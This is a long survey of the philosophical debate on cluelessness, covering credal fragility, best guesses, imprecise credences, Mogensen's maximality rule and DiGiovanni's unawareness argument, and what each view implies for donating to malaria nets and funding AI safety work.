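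Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* argues that fragility explains what troubles Greaves and Mogensen. Lewis agrees with them that just assigning numbers to the long-run effects is too glib, but he thinks the mistake is stopping too soon. He imagines that he is about to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation when Mogensen points out everything that might follow. After a few minutes' thought, he concludes that the later effects balance out. Lewis thinks he should act on this estimate if he would have reached it after a thousand years of thought, or if he had only those few minutes to think. Since neither is true, he should keep thinking.

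Simple and complex cluelessness then differ in whether thinking could help. Clicking "donate" now instead of a second later might cause or prevent a hurricane, but Lewis knows he will never find out which. Whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future is also very hard to answer, but he expects that a week or a decade of work on it would change his estimate, even if it left him nearly as uncertain as before.

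This explains much of the discomfort donors feel, since a donor with a fragile estimate is acting before she has done the research that could change it. But it doesn't cover every case Greaves describes. A demographer might have spent her career on whether a larger population is good, and expect no further study to change her mind. Her credence is resilient, so Lewis's account puts her question in the same class as the hurricanes. But the reasons on each side are still dissimilar, and she may have no clear way to weigh them.

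In a footnote, Lewis considers a similar possibility, in which there is an endless series of long-run considerations, each plausibly reversing the sign. He would then be roughly indifferent, as he is about hurricanes. But he is indifferent about hurricanes because two stories match exactly, and the considerations in the series don't match in that way. A consistent defender of best guesses should instead act on whatever credence she is left with, even if it is 51%.

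### Whether the guesses carry information

A best guess is worth following only if it tends towards the truth, and Lewis looks for evidence that it does in geopolitical forecasting. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries, but he gave a probability of 10% the day after the question opened, and no country went on to schedule a referendum.

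Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, which here adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". Lewis's score was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Across all his questions, on subjects he mostly knew little about, Lewis averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone who had refused to narrow her credence might have had no view on an even-money bet that Lewis would gladly have taken.

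He admits that his 10% came mostly from a base rate, meaning how often such things happen, and that no base rate exists for effects on the distant future. He replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates. In 2019, people estimating whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff had to decide how much weight to give press rumours that he was in trouble, with no clear way to tell whether to move from 10% to 11% or to 67%.

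That is a leap, but forecasters have learned from resolved questions roughly how large such leaps should be. No question about whether an action improved the next million years has ever resolved. The forecasting record refutes the claim that precise guesses made in near-ignorance are always worthless, but it is only weak evidence that guesses about the far future do better than chance.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (August 2026) defends best guesses without relying on a track record. He argues that the evidence may support a precise credence even if nobody has a method for finding it. He thinks, for instance, that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad overall, and should trust this judgement more than the combined premises of an argument for cluelessness.

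A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard", whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good because the survivors might build a more peaceful and resilient civilization, and asked why we should trust Chappell's guess over his. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can decide between them, just as none can prove that the past is a guide to the future, so each of us has to look at the claims and judge. The commenter replied that people's judgement about jumping off cliffs deserves trust because those who got it wrong died, but that nothing has weeded out bad judgement about the long-run future.

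Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good invisible ones, a principle that favours Richard. This is plausible for saving a life or preventing a war. It helps less with an AI safety project, whose visible effects may be a few papers and a slightly more useful product.

### Dickens's reply to DiGiovanni

DiGiovanni argues that altruists should suspend judgement about which actions are impartially better, because there are so many possible consequences they have not considered in any detail. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected responses to this argument. In one, published on 17 August, Michael Dickens defends acting on a best guess. Dickens holds that impartial altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities and expected values, even if they never write any down.

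Dickens argues that the problem is not special to altruists. Someone who eats a sandwich might have overlooked a hypothesis on which it kills her. DiGiovanni answers that she understands the relevant mechanisms and that earlier sandwiches did her no harm. Dickens replies that an unknown mechanism is by definition one she doesn't understand, and that she has never eaten this particular sandwich. He says she is extrapolating from imperfect analogies, as is anyone who thinks about the distant future. He sees a continuum from dice to geopolitics to the far future, along which predictions get weaker but guessing never becomes unreasonable.

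Dickens also denies that people must be able to state their reasons. Mathematicians often see that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. Their example shows that unexplained judgement can be reliable, although they have the advantage that proofs and counterexamples eventually correct their hunches.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, someone has no idea whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk, and gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. DiGiovanni thinks she should still have no idea if the number rises to 40,000. Dickens thinks she has learned something from the extra signatures. She may keep wavering, but only because her credence moves more each time she thinks about the question again than it does in response to 6,000 signatures. Her credence is fragile in Lewis's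 sense, meaning that it is precise at every moment but easily moved.

Dickens's last defence is that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. He imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks him which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he has no expectation that one in particular is heavier. When Alice shows him a pebble from the left pile, he infers that the left pile is probably heavier, because a randomly chosen object is more likely to come from the bigger pile.

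A commenter objected that the pebble is strong enough evidence to override the earlier hints, so the case doesn't show that they had cancelled out. A better test would be a faint wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who bets because of the dust must have started at exactly 50%, and the two sides disagree about that starting point. The objection works against the claim that the hints cancel out, but the best-guess view doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that Dickens have some credence about the piles, which could be 52%.

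DiGiovanni answered Dickens on 1 September, in a post about misunderstandings of his argument. He considers a comparison arbitrary if, on balance, the person making it has no more justification for that verdict than for another. Lacking a formal justification isn't enough to make it arbitrary. He accepts that sandwiches and the far future differ only in degree, but thinks the imprecision about the far future is large enough to leave options incomparable. He attributes much of the disagreement to Dickens's explicit decision to set imprecise probabilities aside. He seems to be right, because Dickens assumes there is a best number to act on, whereas DiGiovanni argued in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that choosing one can be too arbitrary.

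If the difference is one of degree, judgement must become untrustworthy at some point. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story published on the same day as Dickens's essay and not in reply to it, examines this point. The stations on a railway line are choices, each less clear-cut than the one before. The first is the choice not to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Later ones include stopping a hostile superintelligence, persuading the US government to take nuclear risk more seriously, and building the AI safety community.

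The risk of backfiring grows from one case to the next. Stopping the superintelligence might deprive humanity of a lesson that would have protected it later, but that is too unlikely to matter. Warning the government about nuclear war might make it more afraid of Russia and readier to retaliate, which is harder to dismiss. One person who has worked through the cases many times always stops relying on her best guess well before the first realistic choice, though she can't say exactly where the border lies.

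Buhler's puzzle gives Dickens some support, because a person who trusts her judgement at the early stations needs a reason to stop trusting it later. But the early and late stations can still differ greatly even if there is no sharp line between them, and Buhler leaves open whether any real choice resembles the early ones, where her judgement can be trusted. A commenter added that the button is an easy case because its description states the long-run outcome, whereas no real option comes with such a description.

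The essay competition held that week drew 76 entries, according to Will Aldred's *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026). Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the essays, which did not significantly change their minds. Two of the three had written leading arguments for cluelessness, so their reaction is weak evidence about who is right.

### What a best guess implies for AI safety

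Suppose a safety project would lower the risk of extinction by one in two million if it works, and raise it by the same amount if it backfires. On the population figures that Greaves and colleagues use, this means 50 million expected lives gained or lost. With a credence of 55% that it works, the project saves 5 million lives in expectation. With a credence of 50.1%, it saves 100,000. The expected value is zero only at exactly 50%, and someone who has weighed several dissimilar considerations is unlikely to end up there. Doubt about the sign therefore makes the work look less valuable, but one option almost always still has the higher expected value.

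A funder who follows her best guess may have to reject the project. At a 49.9% chance of success, the expected result is 100,000 lives lost, so she should refuse to fund the work and perhaps should pay to stop it. Backfires may also be larger than successes. In the earlier example, if failure would do 125 units of harm instead of 100, the expected value falls from +10 to −1.25. A project certain to produce 15 units of good would also be better than the original 55/45 gamble, so she has reason to look for safety work with a clearer sign, even if its possible benefit is smaller.

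Some people probably reason this way already. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?* guesses that most of those who first raised the alarm about artificial general intelligence had confidence intervals that "comfortably straddled zero". If so, they thought harm was a serious possibility and went ahead anyway. That is not inconsistent, since the outcomes in the 55/45 case also lie on both sides of zero while their average is positive.

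The view becomes harder to accept when a faint guess about the far future competes with a measurable benefit. Lewis argues that consequentialists need only a balance of probabilities, and that withholding judgement does worse than guessing if the guesses tend towards the truth at all. This is persuasive when the alternative is a coin toss. But suppose the funder at 50.1% could instead buy malaria nets that would save a thousand children. By her estimate, the gamble saves 100,000 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many. If her extra tenth of a percentage point reflects nothing real, she has given up a thousand lives for a gamble that is as likely to do harm as good.

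## The view that imprecise credences leave rival options permissible

A funder with a credence of 50.1% that a project will work may have no better grounds for that number than for 49.9%. Greaves explores the suggestion that rationality then forbids the funder to settle on either. On this view, if her evidence does not favour any one of several probability functions, she should keep all of them in her representor. She then has no single expected value on which to base her choice.

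Suppose that a safety project, option A, will make the future 100 units better if it works and 100 units worse if it backfires. The funder's representor contains two probability functions. The chance that the project works is 51.5% on the first and 49.5% on the second, so A has an expected value of +3 on the first and −1 on the second, written (3, −1). Option B, doing nothing, has expected values of (0, 0), so A is better on the first function and B on the second. In Greaves's model, cluelessness means that the option with the highest expected value differs between functions in the representor, as it does here.

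### Greaves's three criteria

An agent with imprecise credences needs a new test of which acts are permissible. Greaves compares three, each of which amounts to maximizing expected value if the representor has only one member:

- The liberal criterion: an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has higher expected value on every function.
- The restrictive criterion: an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has higher expected value on any function. The act must therefore be best, or tied for best, on all of them.
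- The supervaluational criterion: an act is determinately permissible if it is best on every function and determinately impermissible if it is best on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

On the liberal criterion, A and B are both permissible, and the funder has to choose between them arbitrarily. Greaves doubts that this explains why donors find such choices so uncomfortable. In the philosophical story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A sensible agent in its place would pick either bale without unease. If the funder's options are both permissible, the funder seems to have no more reason for unease than that agent.

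On the restrictive criterion, neither option is permissible, because each is worse than the other on one of the functions. The funder therefore faces a moral dilemma. This is surprising for consequentialists, since most philosophers think consequentialism leaves no room for dilemmas. In the familiar kind of dilemma every option is abhorrent, as when someone can save a group of prisoners only by killing one of them, but funding a project or declining to fund it need not be. Even people who think every option in a dilemma is wrong usually agree that one should choose the lesser evil. If no option is the lesser evil, Greaves thinks it is perfectly acceptable to pick arbitrarily, as Buridan's ass should.

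The third criterion comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. A man with thinning hair counts as bald on some reasonable ways of drawing the line and not on others, so supervaluationists hold that it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats each function in a representor as one way of drawing the line and applies the same idea to permissible action. In the funder's case, exactly one option is permissible on each function, but which one varies between functions. It is therefore determinate that A and B differ in status, but indeterminate which is permissible. The funder wants to do what is permissible and has to choose, but there is no definite fact about which option that is. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why the funder's discomfort is deeper than that of Buridan's ass, which knows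 that either bale is fine.

One could reply that A and B still share a status, since both are indeterminately permissible, so the funder can pick arbitrarily after all. Greaves, who calls her exploration preliminary, answers that the statuses that matter are permitted, required and forbidden, and that indeterminacy is arguably not a fourth. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams calls the discomfort "angst" and denies that knowing an act is indeterminately permissible is enough to produce it.

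A simpler explanation of the discomfort is that the ass loses nothing by choosing arbitrarily, whereas a great deal may depend on the funder's arbitrary choice. In her lecture slides, Greaves considers this explanation for people who arbitrarily adopt a precise credence. She has misgivings about it, because such people can always use the credence they have adopted to endorse their choice. But a funder who keeps both credence functions cannot reassure herself this way.

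The funder's choice also differs from the ass's because the funder's options are incomparable, whereas the bales are equally good. Adding a handful of hay to one bale would make it the one the ass should take. But adding half a unit of value to option A, making it (3.5, −0.5), still leaves A better on the first function and worse on the second. The liberal criterion gives the same verdict in both cases despite this difference. Greaves's argument for the third criterion also depends on the discomfort being a sign of something deep, and she allows in her slides that the liberal or restrictive criterion may be right if it isn't.

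### The maximality rule

Mogensen uses the liberal criterion under another name, the maximality rule, and derives it from a definition of preference. Let R be the agent's representor and let Eₚ(X) be the expected value of option X on a function p in R. She strictly prefers X to Y if and only if Eₚ(X) > Eₚ(Y) for every p in R. She is indifferent between them if and only if Eₚ(X) = Eₚ(Y) for every p in R. If O is the set of available options, the permissible ones are those that she does not disprefer to any other:

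M(O) = {X ∈ O : there is no Y ∈ O such that Eₚ(Y) > Eₚ(X) for every p ∈ R}

Few people would deny that she should prefer an option that is better on every function. The rule is distinctive because it gives her no preference in any other case. She neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor is indifferent between them. Mogensen counts this in the rule's favour, quoting Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". Rival rules, such as judging each option by its lowest expected value, produce a preference in such cases, but Mogensen thinks each has its own drawbacks.

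Now suppose the funder could support a better-run version of the project, option C, with a 52% chance of working on the first function and 49.75% on the second. Its expected values are (4, −0.5). C is better than A on both functions, so A is no longer permissible. But C is better than B on the first function and worse on the second, so B and C are both permissible. The funder may do nothing or fund the better-run version, but she may not fund the original.

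Adding C makes A impermissible but not B, although both were permissible before. This could not happen if options were ranked on a single scale of value, because A and B would be tied for best and C would rule out both or neither. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), argues that rational choice need not work this way when options are good in different ways. His example is a fast racing car that beats a more manoeuvrable one in a two-car race but loses to it when there are other cars on the track.

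### Mogensen's argument about charities

Mogensen circulated *Maximal cluelessness* in 2019 and published it in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. He mainly compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013 Make-A-Wish arranged for Miles Scott, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco as "Batkid", foiling a staged bank robbery. Two philanthropists paid the city's costs of about $105,000.

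An average wish costs about $7,500, while buying and distributing a malaria net costs about $4.50. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving the life of a child under five with nets cost about $4,480. When it included the nets' other benefits, it estimated that doing as much good as saving one such life cost between $757 and $3,197. On those figures, the price of an average wish, spent on nets, would do as much good as saving the lives of between two and ten young children.

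Peter Singer concludes that effective altruists should choose the nets. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton have argued that even a donor with no duty to give must, if she gives, choose the more effective charity, unless she has an adequate personal reason to favour another. Mogensen questions whether the nets are the better choice even for a donor who cares only about the impartial good. His argument has four premises:

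1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and equivocal to support precise probabilities, so a rational donor has imprecise credences.
3. Her representor is wide enough to include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
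4. The maximality rule is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out, so people should avoid conclusions that conflict with it.

If the first three premises are true and the maximality rule is correct, the donor need not prefer the nets to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

The first premise has to be about expected value, because in Greaves's simple cases remote effects dominate the actual outcome but cancel out in expectation. Mogensen argues that the nets' effects do not cancel out, because the nets may affect population, the environment, innovation and economic growth, each of which could slightly change the risk of extinction.

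He cites Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change of one in 10^15 is worth ten lives, which matches the most favourable estimate of how many lives $7,500 of nets can save. Bostrom also calculated that, given a 1% credence in futures with space settlement and digital minds, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives.

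The third premise does not follow from imprecision alone, because imprecise credences can span a narrow range. Suppose again that the later effects of saving a child are worth either 6,000 extra years of healthy life or 6,000 fewer. If the donor's credence that they are good ranges from 0.496 to 0.504, the total expected value ranges from 12 to 108 years. Since it is positive on every credence function in her set, maximality requires her to prefer saving the child to doing nothing. But if the later effects are worth 6 million years either way, her whole range of credences must lie above 0.499995 to give the same result. Larger remote stakes mean that less imprecision is enough to remove the preference, so the first premise gives considerable support to the third.

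Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a rational donor's representor is wide enough, partly because philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a representor should be. Roger White formulated the principle that it should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce gave a counterexample. In it, someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin's bias could be anything, but the credence that it will land heads should be exactly one half. Another obstacle is that people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is.

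The argument therefore rests largely on an intuition about how ambiguous the evidence is. Mogensen thinks this intuition is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. That is reasonable for the claim that nobody knows how malaria nets affect the risk of extinction. It is less convincing for the claim that a rational person must take seriously a credence function on which the nets do more harm than good, because defenders of best guesses will reject that claim.

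The fourth premise is deliberately weak, which limits what the argument can establish. Someone who thinks the maximality rule has a one-in-ten chance of being correct cannot rule it out, but she can still be fairly confident that an impartial donor should choose the nets if she thinks some better rule supports them.

Adding other charities might also change the result. Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value only on functions where the nets have bad later effects, for instance because they increase a population that is already too large. On those functions, a family-planning charity would presumably do better than either. Make-A-Wish might then be best on no function, which would make it impermissible under the stricter rule that an option must be best on at least one. (Mogensen calls this "the liberal rule", which differs from Greaves's liberal criterion.) Under maximality, Make-A-Wish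 remains permissible unless a single rival is better on every function. Mogensen also wonders whether any family-planning charity has strong enough evidence behind it, because many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist priorities are correct, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them while taking both the far future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously. He compares this problem to other sceptical arguments that philosophers cannot answer but do not believe. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen gives no justification for his inclination. The objection has some force. People reasonably trust their belief in the external world more than any argument against it because they perceive the world all the time,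 whereas nobody has ever observed the total effects of a donation.

### Extinction risk and AI

A donor who accepts that the far future matters most may turn to projects that aim to improve it directly. Mogensen's examples include spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology and AI. He says there is no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is likely to appear soon. The idea that people could deliberately shape the future of civilization arguably goes back only to Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and William Godwin, and the results would take too long for anyone to observe. Donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which Mogensen says have a poor record where people can test them.

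He therefore expects that maximality will not require an impartial donor to support this work, though he says the question needs further study. His case here is less developed than his case about the nets. Weak evidence that a project works does not make it optional under maximality. If a project would probably achieve nothing but had a slightly positive expected value on every function in the donor's representor, she would have to prefer it to doing nothing. The project is optional only if, on at least one of those functions, it does harm in expectation or some other use of the money does more good.

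Mogensen gives specific reasons why malaria nets might do harm, but he gives none for work on AI risk. The most obvious reason is that a safety project may also speed up AI development. If the donor cannot weigh that against the benefits, her representor may well include functions on which the project has a negative expected value. The project's ranking against other charities is even less likely to be the same on every function, because those charities also have uncertain effects on the far future.

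Large policies raise the same problem. *A note against the maximality rule* describes an agent whose credence that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If the pause would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value ranges from −10 to +30. Maximality permits both supporting the pause and not supporting it, even though the pause has positive expected value across three-quarters of the credence range. The proportion makes no difference, because one credence function that ranks the options the other way is enough to prevent a preference. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the verdict can then depend on an arbitrary decision about which outlying functions to include.

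### Permissible and pointless

Mogensen's argument does not imply that AI safety work is pointless. A pointless project makes no difference, or has the same expected value as doing nothing on every function. Option A will make the future either 100 units better or 100 units worse, and its expected value differs from zero on both functions. The funder has no preference between A and doing nothing because she cannot compare them, though her choice may matter a great deal.

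Bradley distinguishes two ways to interpret the set of options that a decision rule leaves available. On the strong interpretation, the remaining options are all equally good. On the weak interpretation, the rule has only rejected the others. A vegetarian who rejects every dish on a menu that contains meat has not judged the remaining dishes equally good. Bradley suggests that people with imprecise credences may have to make do with rules of the weak kind. If so, calling a safety project permissible neither recommends nor criticizes it.

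The verdict applies equally to people who want the work to stop. To show that a funder must withdraw her money, they would need an alternative that is better on every credence function, and they have no more evidence about the far future than she does. Maximality gives no special status to doing nothing, so the funder can act before resolving her doubts. This partly answers an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jon Williamson, that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The funder may choose any permissible option, although the rule gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

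Most people can choose among the permissible options for other reasons. A researcher may continue with AI safety because she is good at it, has made commitments to colleagues, or cares especially about the people it might protect. But she can no longer claim that anyone who wants to do the most good is required to support her work. An organisation that raises money on that claim would lose its main argument. An agent who cared only about the impartial good would have no other reasons to choose by and would have to pick arbitrarily.

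Mogensen reaches these conclusions from known considerations, such as population growth and the pace of innovation. Buhler argues that he therefore understates how uncertain donors should be. Mogensen leaves out both the crucial considerations that nobody has discovered and what alien civilizations might do with the parts of space that humans never settle.

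## The view that unknown considerations require suspended judgement

DiGiovanni begins with the considerations that people have missed or can describe only vaguely, which Mogensen leaves out. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the grounds that it is better for everyone, everywhere and for all time. He made the argument in four posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, restated it in a summary in June 2026, and answered misreadings of it that September.

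He calls the problem unawareness, and it takes two forms. Some possibilities have never occurred to a person. An altruist could want a superintelligent system built as soon as possible, to protect humanity from other dangers, if she had never heard that it might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Other possibilities have occurred to her only in outline. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers both futures in which the AI destroys all life and futures in which it keeps billions of people in comfort, which differ enormously in value.

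DiGiovanni brings Bostrom's undiscovered considerations back into a debate that Greaves had framed around known reasons. He can do so because people can have reasons to expect certain things about considerations they have not discovered. For example, someone might suspect that a project's supporters have overlooked its dangers and that cautious people have overlooked its benefits. Someone who cannot weigh these suspicions against each other meets Greaves's conditions.

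DiGiovanni therefore regards unawareness as a major source of complex cluelessness, though he keeps the two ideas separate. He also thinks unawareness covers more than crucial considerations, because a person could know all of them and still be unable to picture the chains of cause and effect that follow from her action.

### The three premises

The June 2026 summary divides the argument into three premises:

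- The normative premise: to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect this. Nor does she have reason to expect that her idealized self would favour B or rank the two equally.
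- The empirical premise: everyone's understanding of total consequences is in fact that coarse, for every pair of actions.

The normative premise requires an agent to have only a rough, informal expectation of what her idealized self would conclude, not knowledge of it. DiGiovanni accepts that there are impartial reasons for many actions. For example, malaria nets save children, which is a reason to donate them. He denies only that a donor can show that the reasons to donate outweigh the reasons not to.

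### From hypotheses to a set of expected values

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), the third of the four posts, gives a model for comparing strategies. The model starts with the awareness set, which contains every hypothesis that the person comparing them can think of. In DiGiovanni's toy example, the three hypotheses are takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, by one aligned with fairly benevolent humans, and by one aligned with fairly malevolent humans. He then adds the catch-all, a hypothesis that covers every possibility the person has not thought of.

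The person next divides each hypothesis into "fine-grainings", which are more specific versions of it. For example, a misaligned superintelligence might turn all of reachable space into paperclips, or it might leave 1% of space to humans. These are still sketches of possible worlds, but she gives each a definite value. She cannot say exactly how likely each one is, so she keeps a set of probability distributions over them. In DiGiovanni's example, one distribution gives the paperclip outcome a weight of 0.8 and the 1% outcome 0.2, and another reverses the weights.

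Let P be her set of distributions, f a fine-graining and v(f) its value. The "unawareness-inclusive expected value" (UEV) of a strategy s is a set of numbers, one for each distribution:

UEV(s) = {Σ p(f | s) v(f) : p ∈ P}

One strategy is better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in P. If neither is better, and their expected values are not equal under every distribution, they are incomparable. Mogensen uses the same test for strict preference, but here it is applied to outcomes that the person can describe only roughly.

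Suppose, for illustration, that the benevolent future is worth 100, the paperclips 0 and the 1% share 1. A misaligned takeover is then worth 0.2 on one distribution and 0.8 on the other. Suppose also that a safety project lowers the chance of such a takeover by one percentage point, and that half of this probability moves to the benevolent future and half to the catch-all. If the catch-all is worth 0, the project has an expected value of about +0.5 on both distributions, so it is better than doing nothing. But if the catch-all could be worth anything from −200 to +200, the project's expected value ranges from about −0.5 to +1.5, and the project and doing nothing are incomparable.

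In this example the sign changes only when the catch-all is worth about −99, which would make the unimagined futures almost as bad as the benevolent one is good. Imprecision alone is therefore not enough for DiGiovanni's conclusion. The range of reasonable estimates also has to be wide enough to include values on both sides of zero. (His own worked example, about research on controlling AI systems, gives such a range.)

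### Biased samples and coarse categories

DiGiovanni gives two grounds for thinking the range is this wide, and credits Jesse Clifton with the key points. The first is that the hypotheses people have thought of are probably a biased sample of all the hypotheses there are. People who like to act may mostly notice considerations that favour acting, and risk-averse people may mostly notice the dangers. What people think of also depends on their interests, whom they happen to talk to, and which ideas caught on early in their community.

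Suppose an advocate has thought of ten equally weighty considerations, eight of which favour her project. If favourable and unfavourable considerations are equally easy to notice, about 80% of all the considerations probably favour it. The figure falls to about 29% if favourable ones are ten times as easy to notice, and rises to about 89% if unfavourable ones are twice as easy to notice. To choose between these estimates, she would need to know how biased her search was, and she has little evidence about that.

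Discovering a new consideration raises the same problem. In DiGiovanni's example, an advocate for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) realizes that her campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. She may have missed many other dangers, or she may be quick to spot dangers, so that most of the considerations she has yet to discover favor the campaign. To update by Bayes's rule, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this danger given each set of considerations the catch-all might contain.

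Philosophers and economists who study growing awareness have looked for a general rule for such cases. One proposal is that when someone thinks of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose a detective thinks the butler is twice as likely as the gardener to be guilty. If she then realizes that the chauffeur could have done it, that ratio should stay the same. But if she realizes that somebody might have copied the butler's key, that weakens the evidence against the butler but not the gardener, so the ratio should change.

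Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because growing awareness makes it less clear which of a person's commitments are old and which are new. This supports DiGiovanni's claim that no formula determines the update. But it does not make every update arbitrary, since the detective can still judge sensibly how much the copied key matters.

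DiGiovanni's other reason is that even the known hypotheses are too coarse. A planner might try to eliminate the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that together cover every case. For the digital minds campaign, she could ask how hard it is to identify sentience, how much the public sympathizes with AIs by default, and how cooperative AIs are. But ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 categories and twenty give more than a million, so she can consider only a few questions.

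Even a fully described category may not settle the campaign's value. Suppose that sentience is hard to detect, that most people want tight control over AIs but would not if they saw them as persons, and that misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. The campaign might prevent terrible mistreatment and encourage cooperation, or it might weaken the controls that keep humans safe. To say which effect is larger, the planner has to imagine more specific scenarios, and she will miss some of those too, so each category needs its own catch-all. DiGiovanni stressed in September that this reason for suspending judgement would remain even if people could justifiably ignore everything they had never thought of.

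One commenter found the danger in the digital minds example far-fetched, and argued that if people search hard for ways a project could backfire and find only far-fetched ones, this is evidence that serious ones are rare. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on the project. People have studied asteroid defence for decades and would probably have noticed most of the important dangers. Work on AI safety is newer, and the worry that it speeds up AI development is not far-fetched.

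### Why the unknowns do not cancel out

One reply is that if people know nothing about what they have missed, the unknown benefits and harms should cancel out in expectation, as they do in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to William MacAskill and to Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk. DiGiovanni answers that this symmetry fails once someone discovers a new consideration. Suppose the campaigner first treats the catch-all as neutral and then finds the danger about sympathy for AIs. She now has some reason to be more pessimistic about the considerations she hasn't found yet and some reason to be more optimistic, and it would be a strange coincidence if these reasons were exactly equal in strength.

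Symmetry can still be a reasonable starting point. Someone may reasonably be 50% confident that the next ball from an urn will be red, even though she knows that one draw will change her mind. But altruists are past the starting point, because they have already found many considerations that reversed their views. They would have to assume that all these discoveries together either left the balance at exactly zero or moved it by some definite amount.

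A commenter on the June summary welcomed the second possibility, arguing that if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest several different directions, and that the overall correction is ambiguous rather than zero. He is right that not knowing the direction does not show that the possible corrections cancel out. But people who defend best guesses can accept this and still make an overall judgement about the size of the correction, so his reply also needs his separate case against precise credences.

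Economists have shown that a precise treatment of the unknown is at least formally possible. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models people who expect to discover things they cannot currently imagine. These people have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are, and they assign a utility to unimaginable consequences, which may not exist. The theory derives these beliefs and utilities from assumptions about how people choose, so it represents someone's attitude to the unknown without determining what that attitude should be.

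Longtermists need to justify the value they assign to the catch-all, a problem the philosopher Joe Roussos raised at an Oxford workshop on global priorities in June 2021, four years before DiGiovanni's posts. One suggestion in the academic literature is to estimate this value from how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. This could help a company launching a new chemical, but nobody has a record of how actions turned out over millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless think longtermists can treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty.

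### Incomparable options and impartial reasons

On DiGiovanni's view, the altruist's two actions are incomparable, so a slight improvement to one of them does not settle her choice. For the same reason, he denies that a gut feeling can settle it, since the feeling is one more piece of evidence and she still cannot say how to weigh it against the rest. If the unknowns did cancel out, the known effects would decide between the actions, or leave her indifferent if those effects were equal too.

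Incomparability also makes it less useful to find a project that is better than doing nothing. Suppose one project has expected values of +2 and +1 on two probability distributions, while another has +10 and −5. Only the first is better than doing nothing on both, but neither project is better than the other on both. An altruist who cares about total consequences therefore has no overall reason to prefer the first.

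One project's uncertain sign can also make another's uncertain. Suppose a safety project is worth +3 on both distributions, but it recruits someone who would otherwise have carried out the project worth +10 on the first and −5 on the second. Its net value becomes 3 − 10 = −7 on the first distribution and 3 + 5 = +8 on the second. This can easily happen when projects compete for the same researchers and donors.

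DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't imply that nothing matters. It applies only to impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone whom an action might affect, however distant, and to other values that reach very far into the future. It doesn't affect impartiality in the sense of applying the same rules to everybody, as a judge does. Honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide a person who has no idea how her actions will affect total welfare. But concern for the impartial good gives her no more reason to work on AI safety than to spend the time with her family.

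DiGiovanni accepts this result even in extreme cases. He thinks a person obviously should not kill her family, but only because other moral norms forbid it. He does not think it obvious that killing them would lower total welfare across the universe. Many people will take this as a sign that one of his premises is false. Chappell argues in the same way about nuclear war.

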